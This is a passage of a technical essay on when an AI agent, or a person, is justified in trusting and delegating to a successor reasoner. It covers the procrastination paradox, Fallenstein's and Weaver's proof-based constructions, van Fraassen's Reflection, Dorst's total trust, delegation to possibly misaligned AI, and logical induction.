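3. Tᵢ therefore proves that an agent after i will press the button.
4. By the rule, agent i doesn't press it.

This holds for every i. No agent presses the button, although every theory in the series proves that a later agent will.

The theories can still be consistent, because they have models in which the whole numbers continue past the ordinary ones into infinitely large numbers. In such a model, an agent with an infinitely large number presses the button, but no agent we could reach by counting from zero does.

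### Proving less about the successor

The theorem applies only if each theory proves the next one *sound*. Fallenstein, building on work with Christiano and others, showed that an infinite chain of true theories is possible if each proves only that the next is *consistent*. The construction keeps the condition ψ(n), now about set theory with the axiom of choice, and defines Tₙ as Peano Arithmetic plus "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". If set theory is consistent, then every Tₙ is consistent and its extra axiom is true.

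A consistent successor can still be wrong about many things, but its consistency guarantees that any Π₁ claim it proves is true. A Π₁ claim is one that a single checkable counterexample would refute. "The plant never explodes" is a Π₁ claim if a computation can settle whether the plant has exploded by any given time. Suppose the successor proves this claim, but the plant explodes on day 412. Peano Arithmetic could then prove that the plant explodes on day 412, and so could the successor's theory, which contains Peano Arithmetic. The theory would therefore contradict itself. A parent that knows the theory is consistent can thus accept the successor's claim.

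Each theory in the chain is weaker than the one before, since Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't. But the loss soon becomes slight. Fallenstein showed that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. This is because ordinals can't descend forever, which is also why the countdown from Z₇ failed.

This is probably the best proof-based result for something like a chemical plant, where the main concern is preventing a disaster. It gives an agent no reason to put off pressing the button, because "someone will press it eventually" isn't a Π₁ claim. No day's observations could refute it, and a consistent successor might prove it even if it is false.

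Fallenstein and Soares extended the approach to agents that maximize reward, provided that they discount later rewards. If a reward is worth 10 per cent less for each day of delay, the rewards after day 100 make up at most about one part in 38,000 of the greatest possible total. An agent can therefore set an upper limit on what any plan can earn after a given day, and the limit shrinks towards zero as that day gets later. The claim that one plan earns at least as much as another then becomes a claim about what happens by each finite day, and the figures for a single day could refute it. Discounting also removes the reason to procrastinate. Pressing the button today is worth 1, pressing it tomorrow is worth 0.9, and a true theory can't prove that waiting is at least as good.

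But discounting is a choice about values, and the mathematics doesn't justify it. An agent that discounts at this rate would accept the ruin of everything after day 100 for a tiny gain today. A much lower rate would make that date later. But someone might reasonably hold that a civilisation that continues indefinitely is much better than any that lasts a fixed time and then dies, and a discounting agent has to deny this.

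The paradox arises only when no agent knows of a last step. If the agents know that the tenth of them is the last, the tenth has nobody to leave the button to and will press it. With a known deadline, the parent also knows how many levels of axioms it needs at the start. The infinite case still matters because it reveals a fault in the system of reasoning, which approves waiting at every step even though the agents will never press the button if they all wait. If the system approves this plan by relying on proofs of a later press that never happens, we should be less willing to accept its approval of other plans.

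### Assertible instead of true

Weaver proposed a different way to avoid the step from "the successor proves φ" to "φ is true". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics means a proof that actually establishes its conclusion, whichever formal system it belongs to.

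Weaver's axioms include "capture", the principle that if φ, then φ is assertible. This makes sense in the intuitionistic logic he uses, where establishing φ means having a proof of it, but it would be odd if φ could be true without anyone having a reason to believe it. He leaves out the reverse principle, that if φ is assertible, then φ, because it would imply that every justification is correct, including those that rely on the principle itself.

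A version of the liar paradox shows why both choices matter. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If we assume L, then L is not assertible, but capture implies that it is, so L is false. With the reverse principle, we could then derive a contradiction. If L were assertible, it would be true, but we have just shown that it is false, so L is not assertible, which is what L says. Without the reverse principle, the argument stops at the proof that L is false. Intuitionistic logic also blocks another problematic argument, because it doesn't let us assume that L either is or isn't assertible.

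A system with these axioms can prove, in a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. It has an axiom stating that its basic axioms are assertible, and capture applies to that axiom too. The rules of inference preserve assertibility, so the system can check a proof of any length line by line. It can even prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system can't infer from this that it is consistent.

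Weaver then lets an agent act on "φ is assertible" whenever it could act on φ. The AI that saw a lemma on a theorem prover's screen could now use it, since a proof makes the lemma assertible. The rule also helps an agent that has proved "either this action is safe, or it is provable that it is safe" without proving either half. Weaver's earlier rule about layers of provability wouldn't let that agent act. But if the action is safe, capture makes its safety assertible, and if its safety is provable, that also makes it assertible, so the agent can act under the new rule.

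The rule adds no risk if the arithmetic the agent started from is sound. Weaver proved that the enlarged system then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on for any finite number of layers. If the original arithmetic is consistent but not sound, the guarantee fails. An agent that starts from Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" can prove that "0 = 1" is assertible, and the new rule would let it act on that.

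Weaver found a successor's actions harder to trust than its judgment, because the parent has to approve in advance every judgment behind those actions. Formally, if the successor acts only when it can prove that its action achieves G, the parent can conclude only that G is assertible. If the parent relaxes the successor's standard to "G is assertible", the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that G is assertible. The parent's conclusion always has one more layer of assertibility than the successor's standard, so the parent needs a laxer one.

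To keep the chain going, Weaver gave each agent a number of layers, κ₁ for the first, κ₂ for the second and so on, with each number one larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever. But a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these symbols, and we can always find ordinary whole numbers that fit those, so adding the symbols introduces no contradiction. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He thought that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions had a similar "nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem.

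Weaver's agents all use one formal system, which has no false axiom about ZF. But the argument that lets the first agent switch on the second works for any goal G, including "someone eventually presses the button". A chain of these agents could therefore leave the button to one another forever, each with a valid argument for doing so. Weaver's guarantee about false sentences doesn't prevent this, because it covers only an ordinary finite number of layers, and κ₁ isn't such a number.

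### Credences and the button

Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in Christiano's probabilistic logic "in almost the same form". Fallenstein's 2014 paper, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, sets out this result. The reflection principle, which makes an agent certain of its credences to within any margin, is enough to show how the paradox can arise.

Suppose all the agents have the same credences P, which satisfy the reflection principle. Let Eᵢ be the claim that some agent after agent i will press the button. Each agent i presses the button if P(Eᵢ) is below 0.9 and otherwise waits.

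1. Suppose that P(Eᵢ) is below 0.9 for some i.
2. If an agent after i + 1 presses the button, then an agent after i does. So P(Eᵢ₊₁) can't be higher than P(Eᵢ), and it is below 0.9 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P('Eᵢ₊₁') is below 0.9.
4. They are therefore certain that agent i + 1 will press the button.
5. This makes them certain of Eᵢ, so P(Eᵢ) is 1. But we supposed that it was below 0.9.

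So every agent i is at least 90 per cent confident that someone will press the button later (P(Eᵢ) ≥ 0.9), yet no agent ever presses it. Slack makes no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on an exact credence. The same argument works with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.999, and even for agents that wait only when they are certain.

If P(Eᵢ) is above 0.9 for every i, then for each particular agent, the agents are also certain that it won't press the button. These credences are coherent only because the agents give weight to non-standard models, in which an agent with an infinitely large number presses it.

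The paradox also affects agents that use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that make random choices. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers "above" if the program has more than a p chance of outputting 1, and "below" if it has less. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, possibly at random. The programs can also consult the oracle. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above or below 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". The oracle avoids a contradiction by giving the two answers with equal probability, which makes the program's chance exactly 0.5.

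Let Aᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i presses the button, and let Bᵢ be a program meant to output 1 if agent i or any later agent presses it. Agent i asks the oracle whether the probability that Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 is above or below 1, and presses the button if the answer is "below".

If Bᵢ ran the programs for all the later agents, it might never finish, so it uses the oracle to produce an output with the right probability. It picks a random number between 0 and 1 and asks the oracle whether the chance that Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 is above that number. If that chance is 0.7, the answer is "above" 70 per cent of the time.

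Suppose some Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. Bᵢ₊₁ can't have a higher probability of outputting 1 than Bᵢ does, so the oracle would have to answer "below" to agent i. Agent i would then press the button, making Bᵢ certain to output 1, which contradicts the assumption. Every Bᵢ must therefore output 1 with certainty. But when the probability is exactly 1, the oracle can give either answer. If it always answers "below", every agent presses the button. If it always answers "above", no agent does, and its answers are still consistent because each Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does. So agents with this oracle might procrastinate forever, but they don't have to, unlike the agents in the previous example.

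### How errors add up

A chain with a deadline avoids the paradox, but the parent still has to consider ordinary mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent's goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand independent one-in-a-thousand risks. After 5,000 such risks, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

The chance that a whole chain of successors succeeds depends on whether their risks of failure are independent. Suppose 1,000 successors are exact copies working in the same conditions, and the only risk is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the design is flawed. Either all of them have the flaw or none do, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is still 0.999. In a chain of self-improving agents, however, each generation is meant to introduce changes that could go wrong, so the risk of error accumulates.

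A parent can keep the total risk of failure below a fixed limit ε, however long the chain, if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. It might allow ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, even if they aren't independent, and this sum never reaches ε. But each successor then has to be half as likely to fail as the one before. If ε is 0.01, the risk can be at most about one in 100,000 at the tenth step and one in 100 million at the twentieth.

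Such figures would be very hard to establish by testing. A successor that fails on average once in every N cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3N independent tests without a failure. To meet even that standard of evidence, the parent would need 600 tests at the first step, about 300,000 at the tenth and over 300 million at the twentieth.

The risks can shrink more slowly than this. Allowing a risk of ε/(n(n + 1)) at step n, which gives ε/2, ε/6, ε/12 and so on, also keeps the total below ε. The twentieth step needs only about 126,000 tests, although the thousandth needs about 300 million. If the parent knows the chain has exactly 1,000 steps, it can divide ε equally and run about 300,000 tests at each. Any schedule for an endless chain must eventually require more reliability than any fixed standard provides.

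Later successors may well be more reliable, since they should also be more capable. But each parent would have to establish this about a reasoner more capable than itself, and its own inspection would have to be reliable enough to fit the schedule. An agent can halve the margin in the reflection principle at each step without gathering evidence, because the principle already holds for every margin, but it can't halve a successor's error rate this way.

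## What must an agent believe about another agent to be justified in deferring to it?

Before anyone asked how an AI should rely on its successor, philosophers asked how far people should rely on their future beliefs. A person will usually know more later than she does now, but she may also be forgetful or drugged.

### Relying on one's later self

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their future selves as experts. Write P₀ for a person's present credences and P₁ for her credences at some later time. Van Fraassen's Reflection requires, for every claim A and every number r, that

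*P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.*

Suppose an engineer thinks her credence tomorrow that valve 17 is safe is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. Her credence today, conditional on reaching either value, should equal that value, so her overall credence today should be their average, 0.6.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss although the person considers each one fair. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets. Suppose the engineer gives a 50 per cent chance to having a credence of 0.8 tomorrow, but on the supposition that she will, her credence today is only 0.6. A bookmaker can then make three deals with her:

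1. Today he buys from her, for £60, a ticket that pays £100 if the valve is safe. The sale counts only if her credence tomorrow is 0.8.
2. Today they also bet £10 at even odds on what her credence will be. She wins if it is 0.8, and he wins otherwise.
3. If her credence tomorrow is 0.8, he sells the ticket back to her for £80.

If her credence turns out to be 0.8, she loses £20 on the ticket and wins £10 on the side bet. If it doesn't, she loses £10 on the side bet. Either way she is £10 poorer, whether or not the valve is safe.

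### Foreseeing a mistake

The argument seems to have an absurd consequence. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take LSQ knows her later credence, so van Fraassen's Reflection requires her to be 99 per cent confident now that she can fly.

Briggs discusses six such cases. In William Talbott's, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her future credence of 0.1 that she had spaghetti tonight gives her no reason to doubt that she is eating it now. In Frank Arntzenius's, a traveller takes the mountain road to Shangri-la. He knows that if he had gone by sea, the monks escorting him would have replaced his memories with memories of the mountains. Nobody will alter his memories, but when he arrives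 he will be only 50 per cent confident that he came by the mountains, although he can see them now.

Briggs gives the example closest to a parent's situation. An agnostic student is thinking of enrolling at a university whose professors have unusual standards for belief, and she expects that studying there would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. She should become more confident now if the university would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but not if it would only lower her standards. A parent has to make the same distinction about a successor that reasons by new methods.

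Briggs proved that van Fraassen's Reflection follows from the probability axioms when a person is certain of two things. She must be certain that she will conditionalize, which means moving to the credence she already has on the supposition of whatever she learns, and certain that what she takes as evidence will be true. (The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences perfectly.) When she lacks this certainty, she should correct for the mistakes she expects:

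*P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.*

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence that correct updating on true evidence would give her. In Patrick Maher's example, a magician called Persi has a 90 per cent chance of knowing how a coin landed, guesses if he doesn't know, and can persuade anyone that he knows. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95. His listener expects to be certain of heads, so the correction Dᵣ is 0.05.

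Briggs's equation holds for every coherent person, so she can't learn from it how large the correction is. For that, she needs information about how she will form her later beliefs. A small correction may also reflect ignorance. In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock (1994) described a "Rational Joe" who expects to overrate his evidence as much as he underrates it and therefore obeys van Fraassen's Reflection. Briggs points out that a person's expected errors may cancel like this just because she has no idea which way she will go wrong. The errors are unlikely to cancel for a confident safety verdict, because a credence of 0.99 can be too low by at most 0.01 but too high by as much as 0.99.

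According to Briggs, the certain loss in this Dutch book reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. The woman who is about to take LSQ foresees that she will pay £99 for a worthless ticket, and the bookmaker profits from that later mistake rather than from any fault in her present credences. She could escape the Dutch book by becoming 99 per cent confident now that she can fly, but she would be making the same mistake a day early. Van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics with an argument that doesn't rely on Dutch books.

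### When the later self is another agent

Christensen thought that a person whose present and later beliefs conflict is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs replied that people couldn't plan or draw inferences over time unless their earlier and later beliefs fit together better than those of two strangers.

This reply gives a parent much less reason to agree with its successor. Suppose the bookmaker buys the ticket from the parent for £60 and sells it to the successor for £80. He makes £20, but each agent has traded at a price it considers fair, and neither is incoherent. If they share a budget, the parent has a reason to prevent the trade, either by building a different successor or by forbidding this one to bet. But the loss isn't evidence about whether £60 or £80 was the better price.

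However, the parent can derive exact deference to one sort of successor by adapting Briggs's proof. Suppose the parent is certain that the successor starts from the parent's own credences P, learns only truths, and conditionalizes on them. Then the successor's credence Q(φ) equals r exactly when it has learned some evidence E for which P(φ | E) = r. The parent's credence in φ given that Q(φ) = r is an average of its credences in φ given each such E. These all equal r, so the average does too.

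These premises are all about the successor, which they describe as just the parent with more evidence. A successor with better methods might start from different credences, and then the derivation fails.

### Experts that are unsure of themselves

Exact deference causes problems even when the other agent is excellent. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert "modest" if it isn't certain that its own credences are the expert ones. A successor is modest in this sense if it is unsure exactly what its own credences are.

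Dorst gives a simple example in *Evidence*. A panel has two members, Imani and a colleague, and one of them is the expert. Imani is certain that she is. The colleague, who is in fact the expert, has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is. Suppose someone learns that the expert, whoever that is, has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Exact deference would require the same credence. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be the colleague, and the right credence is 0.

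The problem affects every modest expert. If we suppose that an expert has a particular set of credences, then under that supposition we are certain that it has them. A modest expert with those credences isn't certain that it has them, so we can't match all of its credences. Christiano's agent is modest too, because slack keeps it from knowing some of its credences exactly.

Several philosophers have suggested adopting the credences that the expert *would* have if it learned what its credences were. This principle, New Reflection, gives the right answer about Imani, but it allows deference to an anti-expert. Suppose the parent thinks valve 17 is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The successor's credence that the valve is safe is 0.2 if the valve is safe and 0.8 if it is dangerous. If the parent learns that this credence is 0.2, it will conclude that the valve is safe. The successor would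 conclude the same if it learned its own credence and knew how that credence depends on the valve. The parent therefore satisfies New Reflection, although it knows that the successor would bet on the wrong answer in both cases.

### From trust to total trust

Dorst's solution replaces exact values with lower bounds. Simple Trust requires, for every claim φ and threshold t, that

*P(φ | Q(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t.*

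Simple Trust is the trust schema introduced earlier, applied to every claim and every threshold. It allows modest experts because learning that an expert is *at least* 50 per cent confident of a claim shouldn't count against that claim. In the panel example, both members are at least 50 per cent confident that Imani is the expert, so the colleague learns nothing from this fact and keeps a credence of 0.5. Simple Trust also rules out the anti-expert, because if the anti-expert's credence in "valve 17 is safe" is at least 0.8, the valve is certainly dangerous.

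Dorst's full Trust principle extends this to conditional credences:

*P(φ | ψ and Q(φ | ψ) ≥ t) ≥ t.*

Under Trust, if the parent learns ψ and that the successor is confident of φ given ψ, the parent should be confident of φ. Dorst conjectured that an agent that satisfies Trust would always be willing to let the expert decide, but Dorst and colleagues report a counterexample found by computer search. We can restate it as a decision about whether to run a chemical process whose result depends on the state of a catalyst.

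| State of the catalyst | Parent's credence in this state | Successor's credences in fresh, worn and contaminated, if this is the state | Result of running the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | +29 |
| Worn | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 |
| Contaminated | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 |

The parent trusts the successor about each individual claim. For example, if it learns that the successor's credence in "fresh" is at least 0.30, it knows the catalyst is fresh or contaminated, and its own credence in "fresh" rises to 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39. The other claims and thresholds give similar results, including those that involve conditional credences.

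The parent should still not let the successor decide whether to run the process. The successor expects a result of 6.9 if the catalyst is fresh, 0.3 if it is worn and 0.6 if it is contaminated, so it will run the process in every state. But the parent's own estimate is

0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26.

The parent would do better to leave the process off, which gives a result of 0.

Trust fails here because a decision can depend on several credences at once, each weighted by what is at stake. A parent can trust the successor about each credence separately and still disagree with every estimate the successor might form by combining them. Dorst and colleagues therefore apply the principle to estimates. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on the state of the world. Write E_P(X) for the parent's estimate of X, the average of its possible values weighted by the parent's credences,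 and E_Q(X) for the successor's estimate. Total trust requires, for every X and t, that

*E_P(X | E_Q(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.*

If X is 1 when φ is true and 0 when φ is false, an estimate of X is a credence in φ, and the condition reduces to Simple Trust. If X is the result of running the process, total trust fails at t = 0.3. The parent was already certain that the successor's estimate would be at least 0.3, so learning this leaves the parent's own estimate at −0.26.

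### Letting the successor decide

Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust is exactly what a parent needs to hand over decisions. Suppose the successor uses its own credences to pick whichever option it expects to be worth most to the parent. The parent totally trusts the successor if and only if, for every set of options, the parent expects the successor's pick to be worth at least as much as any option the parent could fix in advance.

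The proof is short when there are only two options, A and B. Let X be the value of A minus the value of B. Ignoring ties, the successor picks A when its estimate of X is positive and B when it is negative. Total trust implies that the parent expects X to be at least zero in the cases where the successor picks A. Applying the same condition to −X shows that the parent expects X to be at most zero in the cases where the successor picks B. So the parent expects deferring to the successor to be at least as good as always choosing A or always choosing B.

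Conversely, suppose total trust fails for some X and t, so that the parent's estimate of X, given that the successor's estimate is at least t, is below t. Suppose also that the successor can choose between X and a fixed sum very slightly below t. The successor will take X exactly when its estimate is at least t. The parent expects X to be worth less than the fixed sum in those cases, so it would rather take the sum every time than let the successor choose.

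Suppose the parent's credence that valve 17 is safe is 0.5. It believes the successor's credence will be 0.9 if the valve is safe and 0.2 if it is dangerous. Opening the valve has a value of 10 if it is safe and −40 if it is dangerous, and leaving it shut has a value of 0.

- If the parent decides alone, opening has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so it leaves the valve shut and gets 0.
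- If the valve is safe, the successor calculates 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and opens it.
- If the valve is dangerous, the successor calculates 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30 and leaves it shut.

Delegating is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the parent should do it. With other payoffs the advantage may disappear, but the parent never does worse by delegating. If an accident had a payoff of −100, the successor would leave the valve shut in both cases, and so would the parent. If the payoff were −1, they would both open it. The parent doesn't have to match the successor's credence. If it learned that the successor's credence was 0.9, it would become certain that the valve was safe.

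### Deferring about some questions only

Few experts deserve deference on everything. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whom people trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. We can limit total trust to quantities that depend only on the answer to a given question. This limited trust allows more disagreement than one might expect.

Their example, applied again to valve 17, has four equally likely cases. The valve is safe in cases 1 and 2 and dangerous in cases 3 and 4. The successor's credence that it is safe is 1 in case 1, 0.6 in cases 2 and 3, and 0 in case 4. The successor is overconfident when its credence is 0.6, because the valve is safe in only half of those cases. But the valve is safe in two of the three cases in which the successor's credence is *at least* 0.6, so the parent can still totally trust the successor about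 the valve.

Suppose opening the valve earns 45 if it is safe and loses 55 if it isn't. The successor opens it in the first three cases, for an average result of (45 + 45 − 55)/4 = 8.75. The parent, deciding alone, would leave the valve shut because it would expect to lose 5 by opening it, so it should delegate. If the parent could see the successor's credence before the successor acted, it could raise the average to 11.25 by overruling the successor at 0.6. But a parent that follows the Vingean principle has to decide before it can see the successor's conclusion, and total trust is a condition for deciding at that stage.

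The same parent should not leave every choice to this successor. Suppose the payoffs apply only when the successor's credence is 0.6, and nothing happens otherwise. The successor will still open the valve, and the parent's expected loss is 2.5. The payoff now depends on the successor's credence as well as on the valve, and the parent trusts the successor only about the valve.

### Is a better average score enough?

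People often judge forecasters by their average error, and a parent might do the same with its successor. Dorst and colleagues found that this can mislead. A common measure is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Suppose there are three possible situations:

- With probability 0.4, the valve is safe and the successor's credence that it is safe is 0.9.
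- With probability 0.1, the valve is dangerous and the successor's credence is 0.9.
- With probability 0.5, the valve is dangerous and the successor's credence is 0.4.

The parent's credence that the valve is safe is 0.4. It expects the successor to have an average squared error of 0.165, compared with 0.24 for itself. In the full example, the parent doesn't expect the successor to do worse than itself on any claim. But when the successor's credence is 0.9, the valve is safe only 80 per cent of the time. If opening the valve gains 15 when it is safe and loses 85 when it isn't, the successor will open it at a credence of 0.9, and the parent expects to lose 5 on average each time this happens.

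The parent needs to expect the successor's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues proved that expecting this is equivalent to total trust. They count a measure as reasonable if every coherent agent expects its own estimate to score better than any other number it could name. Some of these measures penalise mistakes near one threshold much more heavily than mistakes elsewhere, so a successor that does well on all of them has no threshold at which its errors would make it a bad choice.

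### What coherence leaves open

Two parents must each decide whether to delegate to the same successor. Both have a credence of 0.5 that valve 17 is safe, and both know their own credences perfectly. They are also certain that the successor's credence will be either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability. The hopeful parent believes it will be 0.9 if the valve is safe and 0.2 if it is dangerous, while the wary parent believes the opposite. With the original payoffs of 10 and −40, the hopeful parent expects to gain 5 by delegating. The wary parent expects to lose 20, because it believes the successor will open the valve only when it is dangerous.

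Both parents are coherent. The probability axioms allow any pattern of correlation between the valve and the successor's credence, and the probabilistic reflection principle constrains only a parent's beliefs about itself. So neither coherence nor self-knowledge implies total trust. The parents disagree about how the successor's estimates vary with the facts, and they could settle this only with evidence about the successor, such as the pass rates for safe and unsafe actions in the earlier plant examples.

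A parent can also have total trust without being justified. The mistaken agent with the reversed list of valves totally trusts a faithful copy of itself, because it expects the copy's estimates to equal its own and considers its own estimates correct. Dorst and colleagues' theorem specifies which belief would make delegation rational from the parent's point of view, but whether the parent should hold that belief depends on its evidence.

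Self-knowledge does matter on the successor's side. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert that no coherent agent can totally trust, although it always gives more credence to the true state than to any other. There are three possible states, and the expert's credences in them are:

- (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if the first state is actual
- (3/8, 1/2, 1/8) if the second is actual
- (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the third is actual

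Suppose an action gains 5 in the first state, loses 1 in the second and loses 10 in the third. The expert's estimates of the action's value in those states are −1/4, 1/8 and −4, so the expert approves it only in the second state, where it loses 1. Anyone who learned of the approval would know the action was a mistake. This happens because the expert is unsure which of the three sets of credences it has. If it knew it had the second set, it would also know that the second state was actual, and it would reject the action.

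A successor that knows its own credences can't have this defect, and at least one coherent parent could totally trust it. But that parent may not be the one deciding whether to build it. The hopeful and wary parents would still disagree about a successor that knew its own credences perfectly.

These results apply to models with finitely many possible states, in which every agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, whereas logical inductors are uncertain about logic. The models also need not contain self-referential claims, but sentences like D, which is about the successor's credence in D itself, rule out total trust about everything a parent can express.

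### Delegation to AI systems

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to people deciding what to delegate to an AI system. It distinguishes being willing to delegate every possible decision from delegating decisions of a particular kind. If the person and the AI have the same values, being willing to delegate every possible decision requires total trust, which, according to the paper, people rarely have reason to give.

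The requirement is much harder to meet when the two agents have different values. Suppose that, on learning exactly what an AI believes and wants, a person would prefer a slow start to the reactor over a fast one. Herrmann and colleagues proved that if she is willing to delegate every decision, the AI must also prefer the slow start, and the same must hold for every other pair of actions. Otherwise we could construct a choice between the two starts that affects the result only when the AI has those beliefs and values. The AI would pick the fast start, so the person would expect to do worse by delegating.

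The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that any two actions can be combined into a third that follows the first if some event occurs and the second if it doesn't. It also assumes that the AI might break a tie either way. The proof depends heavily on the assumption about combined actions, because that assumption brings in choices that nobody may ever face. Herrmann and colleagues accept that a person who limits the range of decisions can tolerate more disagreement.

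Their example is a bet on rain. A person has credence 0.5 in rain and expects the AI to have credence 0.6 if it will rain and 0.4 if it won't, so she thinks the AI is badly underconfident. If a ticket that pays 1 for rain costs 0.9, the AI will refuse it even when its credence is 0.6, although anyone who knew that credence should buy. But she would also have refused the ticket on her own. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating.

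Delegation may also change which decisions arise. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of actions available to an agent its reach. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, another is worth 0, and the third has a negative average, so she leaves it shut. Bob is equally likely to face any of these three or two others, worth 2.5 and 5. On average Alice gets about 0.67 and Bob gets 1.9, so Alice should let Bob choose even if he charges her 1 for it.

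A successor's wider access can also make delegation worse. A successor with access to the plant's emergency vents could make mistakes its parent never had the chance to make. A parent that knew only how well the successor judges valves could not estimate this risk.

A person using the framework has to estimate the AI's accuracy, its values and the situations it will meet herself, and Herrmann and colleagues illustrate their method only with invented cases. They also assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they admit rarely holds for systems built from neural networks. They suggest that a person could learn when to delegate by repeatedly trying it and comparing results, and their preliminary simulations usually settled on the better policy. But they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. At the chemical plant, for example, a single bad trial could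 cause the explosion the parent wanted to prevent.

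## Does logical induction supply trust in another reasoner?

Every agent in Dorst and colleagues' models knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it would gain nothing from a successor that was merely better at mathematics. Real reasoners could gain from one, because they don't have time to work out everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know exactly which program a computer is running and still have no idea what it will print. Similarly, the 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but a person who hasn't calculated it should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7.

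Logical induction is a theory of credences for reasoners with this kind of uncertainty. One of its theorems shows that a reasoner comes to trust its own later credences, even though it can't yet compute them. A parent would like the same theorem to hold for its successor's credences.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. If a reasoner's credence in φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is 0.3, the reasoner will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

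A trader is a program designed to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. Each day it produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. It must produce the rule for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the number of shares traded.

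A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. If the theorem prover later publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit and its possible gains don't. The gains and losses are calculated each day for every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader that bought one share a day would exploit the market. It would risk a limited sum before the theorem was published, and afterwards it would gain 50 cents a day. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices meet this criterion.

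Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It pools the efficient traders into one, with a limited budget for each, and adds more of them every day. On day n, it searches for prices at which the pooled trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the traders' rules are continuous. The pooled trader's total gain therefore never exceeds $1. If any single trader exploited the market, the pooled trader would too, so no trader can exploit it.

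Logical inductors learn patterns long before they can verify them. If a program quickly writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs may be very long, the inductor's credence Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in these theorems below their value and profit once the theorem prover proves them. Much of what follows relies on this result, called provability induction.

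### What an inductor learns about today's credences

An inductor computes its credences, so arithmetic can describe them, and the inductor can have credences about its own credences. According to the introspection theorem, if the inductor's credence Pₙ(φₙ) is between two bounds and more than a small margin away from both, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that it is between them. If the credence is outside the bounds by more than that margin, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not between them. The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink to zero over time.

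This is close to the probabilistic reflection principle, except that a computer can produce these credences and the inductor acquires its self-knowledge gradually. The inductor also handles self-reference in much the same way. If the nth sentence in a sequence is "my credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.8", its credence in that sentence approaches 0.8 as n grows.

The introspection theorem relates a credence to a belief about that credence on the same day. As with Christiano's agent, this doesn't show that the credence is any good.

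### The self-trust theorem

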